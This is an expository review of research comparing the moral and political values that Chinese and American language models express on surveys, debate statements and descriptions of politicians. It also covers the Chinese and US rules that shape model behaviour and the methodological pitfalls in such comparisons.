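Until 2025, nearly all the leading language models were American, so researchers studying model values were in practice studying American products. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that several of them found that OpenAI's GPT models answer moral questionnaires more like people in Western countries than like people elsewhere. Any model trained on the internet might pick up such views, because so much of the internet is in English, or American companies might have trained their models to answer that way. An American model would give the same answers in either case, so researchers need capable models from another country to tell the two explanations apart.

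Some audits still leave open how the values of Chinese and American models compare. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with people who took part in the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on beliefs and morals. On a five-point scale, the models were on average 0.76 points more individualist than people in the countries studied. With 840 answers, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the answers come from only three models, none of them Chinese.

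The question now matters to governments too, because many people outside China use Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to assess "malign foreign influence" through American adversaries' AI systems.

### Weak models and odd answers

Most Chinese chatbots before 2025 were clearly weaker than American ones, and a weak model may give an odd answer because it misunderstood the question. Suppose two models would both call every misdeed on a list wrong if they understood the questions. One understands them all, while the other misunderstands 30 per cent and guesses between "wrong" and "acceptable" on those. The second model will call only about 85 per cent of the misdeeds wrong, and a researcher may conclude that it is more permissive. On a five-point scale, random answers average out at the midpoint, so a model that misunderstands the questions can appear to hold moderate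 views.

This problem affects an early comparison by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*. They tested two Chinese models, ChatGLM2-6B and Ernie-Bot-turbo, and two American ones, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, all in Chinese. They took 514 words for bad conduct from a Chinese dictionary of moral terms and asked the models whether each was moral, first directly and then in a negated form. They also gave the models 472 two-option dilemmas and asked how certain they were of their choices.

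| Result | ChatGLM | Ernie | Gemini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words judged immoral | 74% | 69% | 85% | 93% |
| Same judgment on the negated question | 58% | 53% | 68% | 84% |
| Same choice whether the dilemma was about a man or a woman | 87% | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Choices made with the highest certainty | 12% | 3% | 89% | 52% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that the American models were individualist and firm, and the Chinese ones collectivist and ambiguous. They suggested that the ambiguity might reflect the value Chinese culture places on moderation. A simpler explanation, suggested by the first two rows, is that the Chinese models understood the questions less well. Ernie's 96 per cent in the third row is some evidence against this, since it equals GPT-3.5's score. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because the Chinese models it tested were also the weaker ones.

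The collectivism finding has further problems. The researchers left out the choices made with the lowest certainty when working out which principles each model favoured. This removed 43 per cent of ChatGLM's choices and none of the other models'. GPT-3.5, one of the models tested, wrote the dilemmas, which may have made them easier for it to answer.

Models from 2025 allow a fairer comparison. DeepSeek-V3.1 nearly matched GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge, so it is unlikely to misread a survey question about divorce. Its weakness at cyber tasks matters little for a questionnaire. Researchers still have to choose models of similar ability, and not all do. Haslett and colleagues tested Chinese models including Baichuan2-13B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which are far weaker than Claude Opus 4, one of the American models they tested. Researchers can also ask every question in several wordings and disregard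 answers that change.

### What China requires

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The measures also ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or promotes ethnic hatred, among other things. Providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities, who can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

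National Technical Committee 260 (2024), a Chinese standards body for cybersecurity, published instructions for the assessment. Providers may assess themselves, but they must submit a report when they register. A company that builds its service on another developer's model must choose a registered one.

A national standard based on those instructions took effect on 1 November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of violating core socialist values. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped to draft it. Its tests have numerical pass marks:

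| Test | Minimum questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third bank must include questions about China's system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything about China.

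The rules also affect what a model learns in pretraining. Before collecting text from a source, a developer must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Developers may use foreign text but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text. How strictly the authorities apply these rules is uncertain. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the standard, considers it unclear whether they can enforce the tougher requirements in such a competitive industry.

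The 90 per cent mark applies to what the model writes before any separate filter changes it. A developer therefore has to train at least some of the restrictions into the weights. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these restrictions go with every downloaded copy. The rules don't oblige a company to publish the same weights it uses in China, but preparing a second version takes extra work. Foreign users may therefore get a model shaped by rules that don't apply to them.

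The standard's list covers risks such as threats to state power, separatism, obscenity, discrimination and violations of privacy. It has little to do with whether divorce is acceptable or how much adults owe their parents. A model can therefore pass the tests and still answer many questions about private morality as an American would. If Chinese law is the reason the models differ, they should differ most on politics.

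### What the United States requires

In the United States, companies mostly decide what their models treat as harmful or helpful. In his executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump wrote that the government should be slow to regulate how private companies' models behave. The order covers only models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and their developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

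Developers can meet the second condition partly by publishing the instructions or specifications that guide the model. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an "ideological dogma", so its idea of neutrality is politically contested.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add the two principles to their purchasing policies. Agencies must request documents such as the developer's usage policy and a description of the model, and users must have a way to report biased answers, but the memo sets no pass mark. Agencies may also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a foreign government. A seller of a Chinese model, answering truthfully, would have to say yes to the first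 question and probably to the second. Models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence are exempt from the requirements, but the memo advises agencies to check them too. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies have gradually put the policy into practice. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its contracting staff in May. AI contract rules from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Pentagon published guidance for its own purchases later in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues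 guidance on AI procurements*).

These rules could affect the models the public uses, because a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers. But the rules cannot explain the results of the main value comparison from 2025, because all ten American models that Haslett and colleagues tested came out before Trump signed the order.

### The ideal design

A good comparison would ask models from both countries the same questions in both languages, because language alone can change a model's answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT models took more pro-China positions in Chinese than in English. A researcher who questioned Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English could easily mistake the effect of language for a difference between countries. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, therefore asked each of 17 models ten questions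 about Taiwan in both languages. Liu and colleagues asked everything in Chinese, which also keeps language from distorting the comparison but doesn't show how the models would have answered in English.

The design also needs human answers from both countries. These invented figures show why, with 1 meaning that models and people give identical answers:

| | Similarity to Chinese people | Similarity to American people |
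|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| American models | 0.35 | 0.65 |

A researcher with only the Chinese sample would see 0.40 against 0.35 and might report that Chinese models express Chinese values. The American sample reveals that both groups of models are closer to Americans. Country of origin still has an effect, which the researcher can calculate by comparing the two columns:

(0.40 − 0.35) − (0.60 − 0.65) = 0.10

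A positive result means models lean towards people from their own country more than the other country's models do. If the result is zero, the developer's country makes no difference to which people the models resemble.

Liu and colleagues had answers from no Americans and only 30 Chinese university students, too few to represent even Chinese students. Their results also conflict, since the two American models came closest to the students' choices in the dilemmas but ChatGLM came closest to their ranking of moral principles. Haslett and colleagues write that the study treats the students as stand-ins for Western people, but the study's main text presents them as a Chinese comparison group.

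Finally, two models per country are too few. Suppose that researchers rank the models from most to least individualist and that nationality has no effect. With n models from each country, the chance that all the Chinese models still end up on one side of all the American ones is

2 / (number of ways to choose n places out of 2n)

With two models per country, this is 2/6, or one in three. With four it is 2/70, or one in 35, and with ten it is about one in 92,000. Asking the same models more questions measures those models more precisely, but it doesn't make them more representative of their country.

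The formula assumes that the models are independent, but models from the same company usually are not. The ten American models in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* come from only four companies, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated models would. That study still comes closest to the ideal, with ten models per country, questions in both languages and large human samples from both countries. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024), an earlier benchmark of cultural values, used four models per country and survey data from both populations, but its models, such as GPT-3.5 and Ernie 3.5, date from before Chinese developers had caught up.

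### What "origin" bundles together

Even the ideal design would show only that models from the two countries differ, not whether law, training text, technical design or post-training made them differ. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* therefore makes no claim that regulation causes the differences between Chinese and American models. Further comparisons could separate some of the possible causes:

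| Possible cause | Useful comparison | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Base models from both countries | Base models often do not answer questions directly |
| Post-training | A base model and its finished version | Many developers do not publish the base model |
| Filters on the company's service | The service and the downloaded weights | The service may run a different version |
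| A new law | Models from before and after it | Developers change many other things in the meantime |

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* instead compares how each model responds to pairs of requests that are identical except for one feature, such as whether the political activity takes place in China or in another country. Because both requests go to the same model, general caution cannot explain why it treats them differently. This method can show which political distinctions affect a model's refusals, but not whether the model learned those distinctions from its pretraining text or from its developer's instructions.

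### The case that origin matters little

Chinese and American developers use similar training data and methods, so there is good reason to expect their models to have similar values. About half the text on the internet is in English, by an estimate that Haslett and colleagues cite, and Chinese companies train on a lot of it. Developers in both countries also tend to use post-training to make models helpful, honest and harmless, a standard that American researchers popularised. Haslett and colleagues think the emphasis on avoiding harm may push models towards American answers, because the Americans in their data put much more weight on caring for others than the Chinese participants did. Chinese models may also have picked up American judgments by training on answers from Claude and ChatGPT.

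If Chinese and American models turned out to have similar values, that would count against the idea that models lean towards Western values only because American companies train them to. Shared text, shared methods and copying would remain as possible explanations. But an average over many topics could hide a real difference, because models built with the same text and methods could still differ on the few political subjects where Chinese law requires it.

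Companies in the same country may also differ more from one another than the countries do. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, two American models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were 0.92 and 0.46 points more individualist than the human respondents, so a Chinese model could score between them. Among the Chinese models in *LLM-GLOBE*, GLM-4 consistently gave higher ratings than the others. According to Ko, a study of 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East found that most leaned left or centre-left. A model's size and whether its weights were open did little to predict its politics, and the researchers thought that post-training and the developer's institutional setting mattered more. That setting could mean the company, the country or both.

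*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* also found that the overall gap between Chinese and American models in refusing political requests depended on which models it included. Studies should therefore report results for every model.

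## Survey questionnaires given to models

Chinese language models answer questions about morality more like Americans than like Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues found this pattern in the models they tested from both countries, with almost no difference by country of origin. Studies using other questionnaires mostly found the same, at least for models released up to 2025, though nobody has established the cause. However, a larger study suggests that most models' answers differ more from every nation's than any two nations' answers differ from each other.

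### Twenty models and two questionnaires

Haslett and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires written for people. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 has 36 statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. The statements cover six themes: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity.

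The other 19 questions came from the World Values Survey. In each, respondents rate an action, such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The researchers used only this part of the survey partly because the Chinese data lack answers to some other questions, including those on political regimes. The study therefore provides little evidence about politics, where Chinese law is most likely to make a difference.

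Every model answered in English and in Chinese under three personas: the instructions said it was from China, said it was from the United States, or did not mention nationality. The researchers ran each combination of language and persona 20 times and averaged the ratings, so a model that never refused gave 6,600 answers. They compared the models' answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people on the moral questionnaire, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people on the World Values Survey.

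### How the researchers measured similarity

Some people give high ratings to almost everything. To stop this from affecting the comparison, Haslett and colleagues subtracted each respondent's average from that respondent's ratings and rescaled the results to have the same spread. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each person's list of numbers and each model's. For two lists a and b, it is

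cosine similarity = Σ a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub> / (√Σ a<sub>i</sub>² × √Σ b<sub>i</sub>²)

A result of 1 means that two respondents rank and space the items in the same way, 0 means that their patterns are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposite. Here is an invented example with three items:

| | Ratings | After subtracting the average | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5, 3, 1 | 2, 0, −2 | 1 |
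| American respondent | 5, 2, 2 | 2, −1, −1 | 0.87 |
| Chinese respondent | 3, 5, 1 | 0, 2, −2 | 0.50 |

For the American, the top of the formula is 2 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + (−2) × (−1) = 6, and the bottom is √8 × √6 ≈ 6.93, which gives 0.87. For the Chinese respondent, the result is 4 / (√8 × √8) = 0.50. Rescaling the spread would not change either result. The model is closer to the American because both rate the same item highest, even though the model and the Chinese respondent agree exactly on the third item.

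### A large gap between nationalities and a tiny effect of origin

On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Chinese participants was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to American ones. The gap was slightly smaller for Chinese models (about 0.285) than for American ones (about 0.315). On the moral questionnaire, the gap between nationalities was about 0.175, and the researchers found no evidence that a model's origin affected it.

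On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese participants. This can happen if the Chinese participants disagreed with one another more than the Americans did, because any single set of answers would then resemble theirs less. But Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 models tilted towards the Americans substantially more than the average Chinese answers did. Disagreement among the Chinese participants may therefore explain some of the models' tilt, but not all of it. The World Values Survey data did not have this problem.

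### Care, sex and corporal punishment

The researchers removed items and recalculated the similarities to find out which ones mattered most. On the moral questionnaire, removing the six statements about care narrowed the gap by 0.056, or about a third. Americans and models from both countries rated these statements higher than any others, while Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. Removing the statements about loyalty and authority instead made the models' answers even less like those of Chinese participants.

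In this analysis, the gap on the World Values Survey was 0.278, and no single question accounted for much more than a tenth of it.

| Action | Who found it more justifiable | How much the gap narrowed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | Americans | 0.028 |
| Corporal punishment | Chinese | 0.025 |
| Casual sex | Americans | 0.019 |
| Claiming government benefits illicitly | Chinese | 0.018 |
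| Abortion | Americans | 0.008 |
| Divorce | Americans | 0.007 |

In each case the models' answers were closer to those of the Americans. Chinese and American models clearly differed only on homosexuality, which the Chinese models rated as slightly more justifiable, the reverse of what national opinion would suggest.

### Changing the language or the persona

Haslett and colleagues also measured how much more similar a model was to participants when its language, persona or origin matched their nationality.

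| What matched | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the questions | +0.017 | +0.042 |
| Persona | +0.014 | +0.038 |
| Model's country of origin | +0.004 | +0.008 |

Language and persona each mattered roughly four or five times as much as a model's origin. *AI Bias* gave World Values Survey questions to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama and similarly found that language often mattered more than the choice of model.

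According to the paper's summary, Chinese prompts and personas reduced the American lean only slightly, but their combined effect is substantial. Switching from English to Chinese makes a model more like Chinese participants and less like Americans, so it narrows the gap by about twice the figure in the table, or 0.08. Switching from an American to a Chinese persona narrows it by nearly as much. If the average gap was about 0.30, it would be roughly 0.38 for a model with an American persona answering in English and 0.22 for one with a Chinese persona answering in Chinese. Both would still be closer to Americans.

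On the moral questionnaire, personas worked better on models from the matching country, but on the World Values Survey they worked slightly better on models from the other country.

Researchers can also retrain a model to imitate a particular population, but this may make it worse at imitating others. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) divided survey respondents from the United States, Poland and China into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and asked three models to answer as members of each group. They then trained a Polish model, Bielik, on fewer than 1,200 examples from the five groups it had imitated worst. Its errors on those groups fell by 17 per cent, but the groups it imitated worst changed from older Americans to older Chinese people.

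### Were these frontier models?

Only four of the ten Chinese models were among the leading Chinese releases of late 2024 and 2025: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B, Ernie 4.5 and Kimi K2. Others, such as Yi-34B, were older and much weaker. The American models were also uneven, with GPT-4 from 2023 alongside Claude Opus 4 from 2025.

Weak models tend to do poorly on this kind of question. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict how people in different countries would answer the same 19 questions. The correlation with the real answers was −0.41 for an early Qwen model with half a billion parameters and −0.08 for one with 72 billion. Advanced models such as GPT-4o did much better.

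Including weak models probably didn't create the American lean, because random errors make a model less similar to everyone, which narrows the gap between nationalities. But these errors could explain the small effect of origin. If they reduced the Chinese models' similarity to all participants by a tenth, a gap of 0.315 would shrink to about 0.285, which is what the study found, even if the Chinese models had no special affinity with Chinese people. The 0.03 difference is therefore poor evidence that Chinese companies or laws gave their models a slight Chinese lean.

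### Models that refused to answer

The main analysis of the World Values Survey excluded Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Ernie 4.5 because each refused at least one question in all 20 attempts. This left eight Chinese and seven American models, including only three of the four leading Chinese ones. More models answered when they had a persona, so the analysis with personas excluded only GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Yi-34B. The result came mainly from the same questions in both analyses. Neither analysis included GPT-4 or DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the finding that all 20 models answer more like Americans is secure only for the moral questionnaire.

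Refusals are a bigger problem than ordinary missing data because models refuse the most contested questions, which are often the ones that best distinguish countries. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the instructions they tried.

### How stable are the answers?

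Haslett and colleagues used one wording per language, so they could not see how much the wording itself mattered. Nguyen and Ahmad measured this for 12 models and ten questions. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models that a researcher wants to measure. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations for which it could be calculated, or 42 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was particularly unstable on the question about homosexuality, which mattered most in the World Values Survey comparison. It gave a different rating under 25 of 29 alternative wordings than under the standard one.

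This instability is a serious problem for ranking individual models or detecting an effect as small as 0.03. It matters less for the overall American lean, because random changes in wording would not push 20 models in the same direction. Nguyen and Ahmad also found a Western lean in all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on a map of national values, including four from China. However, they asked everything in English, which may have contributed to the lean.

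Even a stable rating may not predict what a model does. The instructions told models to reply with only a number, which few users would ask for. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* argues that a model may recognise a values questionnaire and give an acceptable answer that does not match the advice it gives users. Haslett and colleagues measured only ratings, so their study cannot settle this.

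An average over many questions can also hide differences in opposite directions. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) had DeepSeek and four Western models rate how acceptable people's behaviour was in various dilemmas. In Mandarin, DeepSeek was stricter than the Western models about behaviour involving institutions (an average rating of 2.36 against 2.84) but more lenient about dilemmas between individuals (2.12 against 1.79). In English, the difference on institutions was much smaller. The paper suggests that content moderation in the Mandarin training data is a more likely explanation than a general Chinese outlook. A second experiment confirmed the strictness about institutions but not the leniency about individuals.

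### Results from another questionnaire

DeepSeek's models also lean American on a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries from 0 to 100 on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave the survey's 24 questions to two DeepSeek and four OpenAI models, in both languages and with and without national personas. They measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the differences between their scores on the six dimensions.

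When asked in English without a persona, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States, or about 11 per dimension. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all six combinations of language and persona. GPT-4.1, an American model, came closest to China, with a distance of 89.25 points when it answered in Chinese without a persona.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025), by the same researchers, compared eight models with six countries. Five models were closest to the United States when they had no persona, and the two DeepSeek models were the furthest from China. Giving DeepSeek-V3 a Chinese persona reduced its distance from China from 314 points to 189, which is still large. Not every model leaned American, though. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, both American models, were closest to Iran.

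Luther and Brown changed the questions to ask what "the average person" feels, because some models would not give answers of their own. Their results may therefore reflect how a model describes the average person rather than what it treats as right. They also set the randomness of the answers to the maximum to imitate the variety of a human population. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-V3's distance from the United States was 68.5 points in one study and 97.1 in the other.

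Czolgowski and Iyasele's results support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Of all the pairings of the three models with a country, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B imitating Chinese respondents was the least accurate. But Qwen3-4B had only about a third as many parameters as the other two models, so it may have been worse at imitation in general.

However, Qwen closely matched Chinese values in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), which did not use a questionnaire.

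### Possible causes of the American lean

Haslett and colleagues suggest three causes and call all of them speculation. They tested none, and later studies offer only indirect evidence.

One possible explanation is the large share of English in models' training text. If this is the main cause, models trained on more Chinese text should answer more like Chinese people. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that it is so simple, because all three Qwen2.5 models they tested landed in the half of the map associated with tolerance and self-expression, despite training on a great deal of Chinese text. They think the lean in that direction may come partly from the questionnaire, which consists of ten questions in English. But Qwen2.5 was also trained on a lot of English text, so its results do not rule out the original explanation. A proper test would train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of English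 and Chinese.

Another possible cause is training models to be harmless, which would account for the high ratings for care. It explains the World Values Survey results less well, because the aim of avoiding harm does not by itself determine whether casual sex is acceptable. Haslett and colleagues point out that even the answers on corporal punishment depend on what the model's trainers counted as harm.

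The third possible explanation is distillation from American models. Haslett and colleagues note that this would still leave unexplained why the American models lean that way. The experiments on DeepSeek's R1 also suggest that training examples about programming would pass on few views about divorce.

Chinese companies could also have chosen these values deliberately, perhaps to suit foreign customers. Haslett and colleagues think the values are more likely an unintended effect of standard data and methods. They also conclude that Chinese models tend to reinforce American values despite the legal requirement to uphold socialist ones. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because they did not measure effects on users.

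### Models that resemble no nation

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models' answers to 242 World Values Survey questions with those of about 95,000 people around the world, rather than in just two countries. Each model answered every question under 625 invented backgrounds, which varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank, giving about 150,000 answers per model.

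The researchers converted all the answers into scores for ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition, achievement and self-direction. They treated each model and each country as a cloud of points and measured the distance between clouds. With a single value, the formula would be

distance² = (difference between averages)² + (difference between standard deviations)²

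Suppose a country has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a model has 0.9 and 0.1. The squared distance between them is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, so the distance is about 0.51, and nearly all of it comes from the difference between the averages. In the real data, such differences made up about 92 per cent of the squared distance.

The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the country they most resembled. Zhang and colleagues also give each model's distance from the global human average, using a simpler measure that ignores the spread. The comparable average for people is 0.527.

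| Model | Country | Distance from the global average |
|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | China | 0.410 |
| Doubao 1.5 | China | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-8B | China | 0.764 |
| DeepSeek Chat | China | 0.920 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 0.945 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 0.608 |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | 0.890 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 1.505 |

Chinese and American models overlap in how far their survey answers are from the average person's. DeepSeek and Kimi K2 are about as far away as GPT-5, while Doubao and Claude Opus 4.6 are much closer.

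Zhang and colleagues also sorted human respondents into five types. Nine of the 12 closed or large models they examined in most detail were closest to the rarest type, which makes up 10.5 per cent of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. This type is most common in South America and Eastern Europe.

Some of the distance between models and people may come from the method. The models answered the questions against hundreds of invented backgrounds, which the human respondents were not given. Most of the prompts were in English. Five language models decided by majority vote which of the ten values each question measured, and some of their choices look odd. For example, all five linked a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although Schwartz's theory has a separate value, benevolence, for concern about people close to you. Such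 errors affect the scores of both people and models, but could still exaggerate the distance between them.

### Closer to Americans and unlike anyone

A model can be closer to Americans than to Chinese people and still be unlike either. Suppose people rate how justifiable divorce is from 1 to 10, and national averages run from 2 to 7, with China at 4 and the United States at 6. A model that answers 9 is closer to the United States, so a study that compared it with only those two countries would find that it leans American. But its answer is two points above the highest national average.

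Nguyen and Ahmad found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two other Western models always rated homosexuality 10 out of 10. A country could average 10 only if every respondent chose it, so these models' answers are much more liberal than the average American's.

The two studies also measure different things. Cosine similarity ignores how strongly someone holds a view. A person who rates three items 4, 3, 3 has a similarity of exactly 1 to someone who rates them 5, 2, 2, although the second person distinguishes between the items much more sharply. The distances that Zhang and colleagues use reflect such differences. A model with an American pattern of answers but more extreme ratings would therefore look very American by cosine similarity and unlike anyone by distance.

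The models' similarity to individual Americans was also far from perfect. Across all languages and personas, their average similarity to participants was 0.43 on the World Values Survey. Similarity was 0.30 higher for Americans than for Chinese people, which implies roughly 0.58 for Americans and 0.28 for Chinese people. On the moral questionnaire, the same calculation gives only about 0.29 and 0.12. It is therefore misleading to call the models' values "American". The models were closer to Americans than to Chinese people on certain moral questions, but this doesn't show that they answer as a typical American would.

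### No test yet of the 2026 Chinese models

There appears to be no published comparison of this kind for Chinese models released in 2026, such as DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 or Kimi K3. Even recent studies tend to compare new American models with older Chinese ones. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from 2026, but its only Chinese model was Qwen3-235B, from 2025.

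The newer models may answer differently from their predecessors. Zhang and colleagues found that values changed measurably between successive releases in the same family, and that later models usually gave more uniform answers. Training a base model to follow instructions also changed its values every time, but the direction varied. Qwen models moved almost directly towards the average human's values, while early Llama models moved in a quite different direction. Asking a model to reason before it answered also shifted its values, most of all towards pleasure and achievement. Haslett and colleagues asked models to reply with only a number, but many people now use Chinese models that reason at length before replying.

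## Free answers, debate statements and practical advice

Few people ask a chatbot to rate divorce from 1 to 10, so researchers have also had models describe politicians, take sides in debates, decide on proposed laws and answer practical questions. Haslett and colleagues found that models from both countries answer questionnaires more like Americans, but the results of these other tests are more mixed. Chinese and Western models describe political figures differently, especially figures connected with China, but take similar positions on Swiss policy. When people ask about laws and public services, the language of the question affects the answer far more than the developer's country does.

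### Describing political figures

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people. The request gave no hint that the researchers were interested in opinions. In a new conversation, each model then read its own description and judged what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-step scale from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers repeated this in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported.

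They also gave each person labels from a list of 61, such as support for human rights or criticism of China, and averaged the scores for each label. Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and minorities. Chinese models were particularly negative about critics of China. The researchers subtracted the overall average for each label and region, so these results are relative. A group of models can be the most critical of certain people and still describe them favourably.

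The contrast was sharpest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were much more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. But these two groups differ in both language and country of origin. The regional averages have the same problem to a lesser degree. Judging by the languages each model supported, about a third of the Chinese models' sets of answers were in Chinese, compared with little more than a tenth of the Western models' sets. Answers in Chinese were friendlier to China on average, so part of the difference between regions comes from language.

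Chinese models also differed from one another when answering in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable than the others to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's ERNIE favoured people associated with central planning. ERNIE leaned relatively towards China and Russia, and Qwen towards the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designs its model for users in China and Alibaba for users abroad. That fits the two companies' businesses, but the study tested only one model from each. American models also differed from one another. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures, and xAI's Grok to nationalist ones.

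The researchers collected the answers in November and December 2024, so the four Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, all predate DeepSeek-V3. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, conceded in an interview for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation". He thinks they could still matter because so many people will use the models.

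### What all the debate statements show

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* reaches the stronger conclusion that models reflect the values of the country where their developers work. The researchers took 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website, and asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed. Each statement had a score from −2 to +2 on at least one of Hofstede's dimensions. For example, agreeing that organ donation should be mandatory counted as −2 on individualism, and disagreeing as +2.

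The main comparison used only the statements on which the American and Chinese groups gave different answers. This exaggerates the gap between them. A statement that both groups answer identically adds nothing to the difference between their averages, so

difference on all statements = share answered differently × difference on those statements

If the groups' averages are one point apart on 10 of 100 statements and the groups agree on the other 90, their averages across all 100 are only 0.1 points apart. A chart of just those ten statements would show a one-point gap.

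The study also reports each model's average over all the relevant statements. The table shows these averages for American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The last column shows the gap between the two countries' averages.

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 | Gap between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
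| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Drive for achievement | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 | Under 0.01 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.14 |

Across the six dimensions, the Chinese and American averages differ by a mean of 0.12 points, while two models from the same country differ by about 0.44 points. Five of the six gaps between countries are in the direction that Hofstede's data on people would predict, but almost entirely because of Qwen. Compared with the American average, Qwen is on the expected side on all six dimensions and DeepSeek on only two. DeepSeek was less accepting of unequal power than GPT-4.1 and more indulgent than either American model. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about Qwen2.5 than about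 Chinese models in general.

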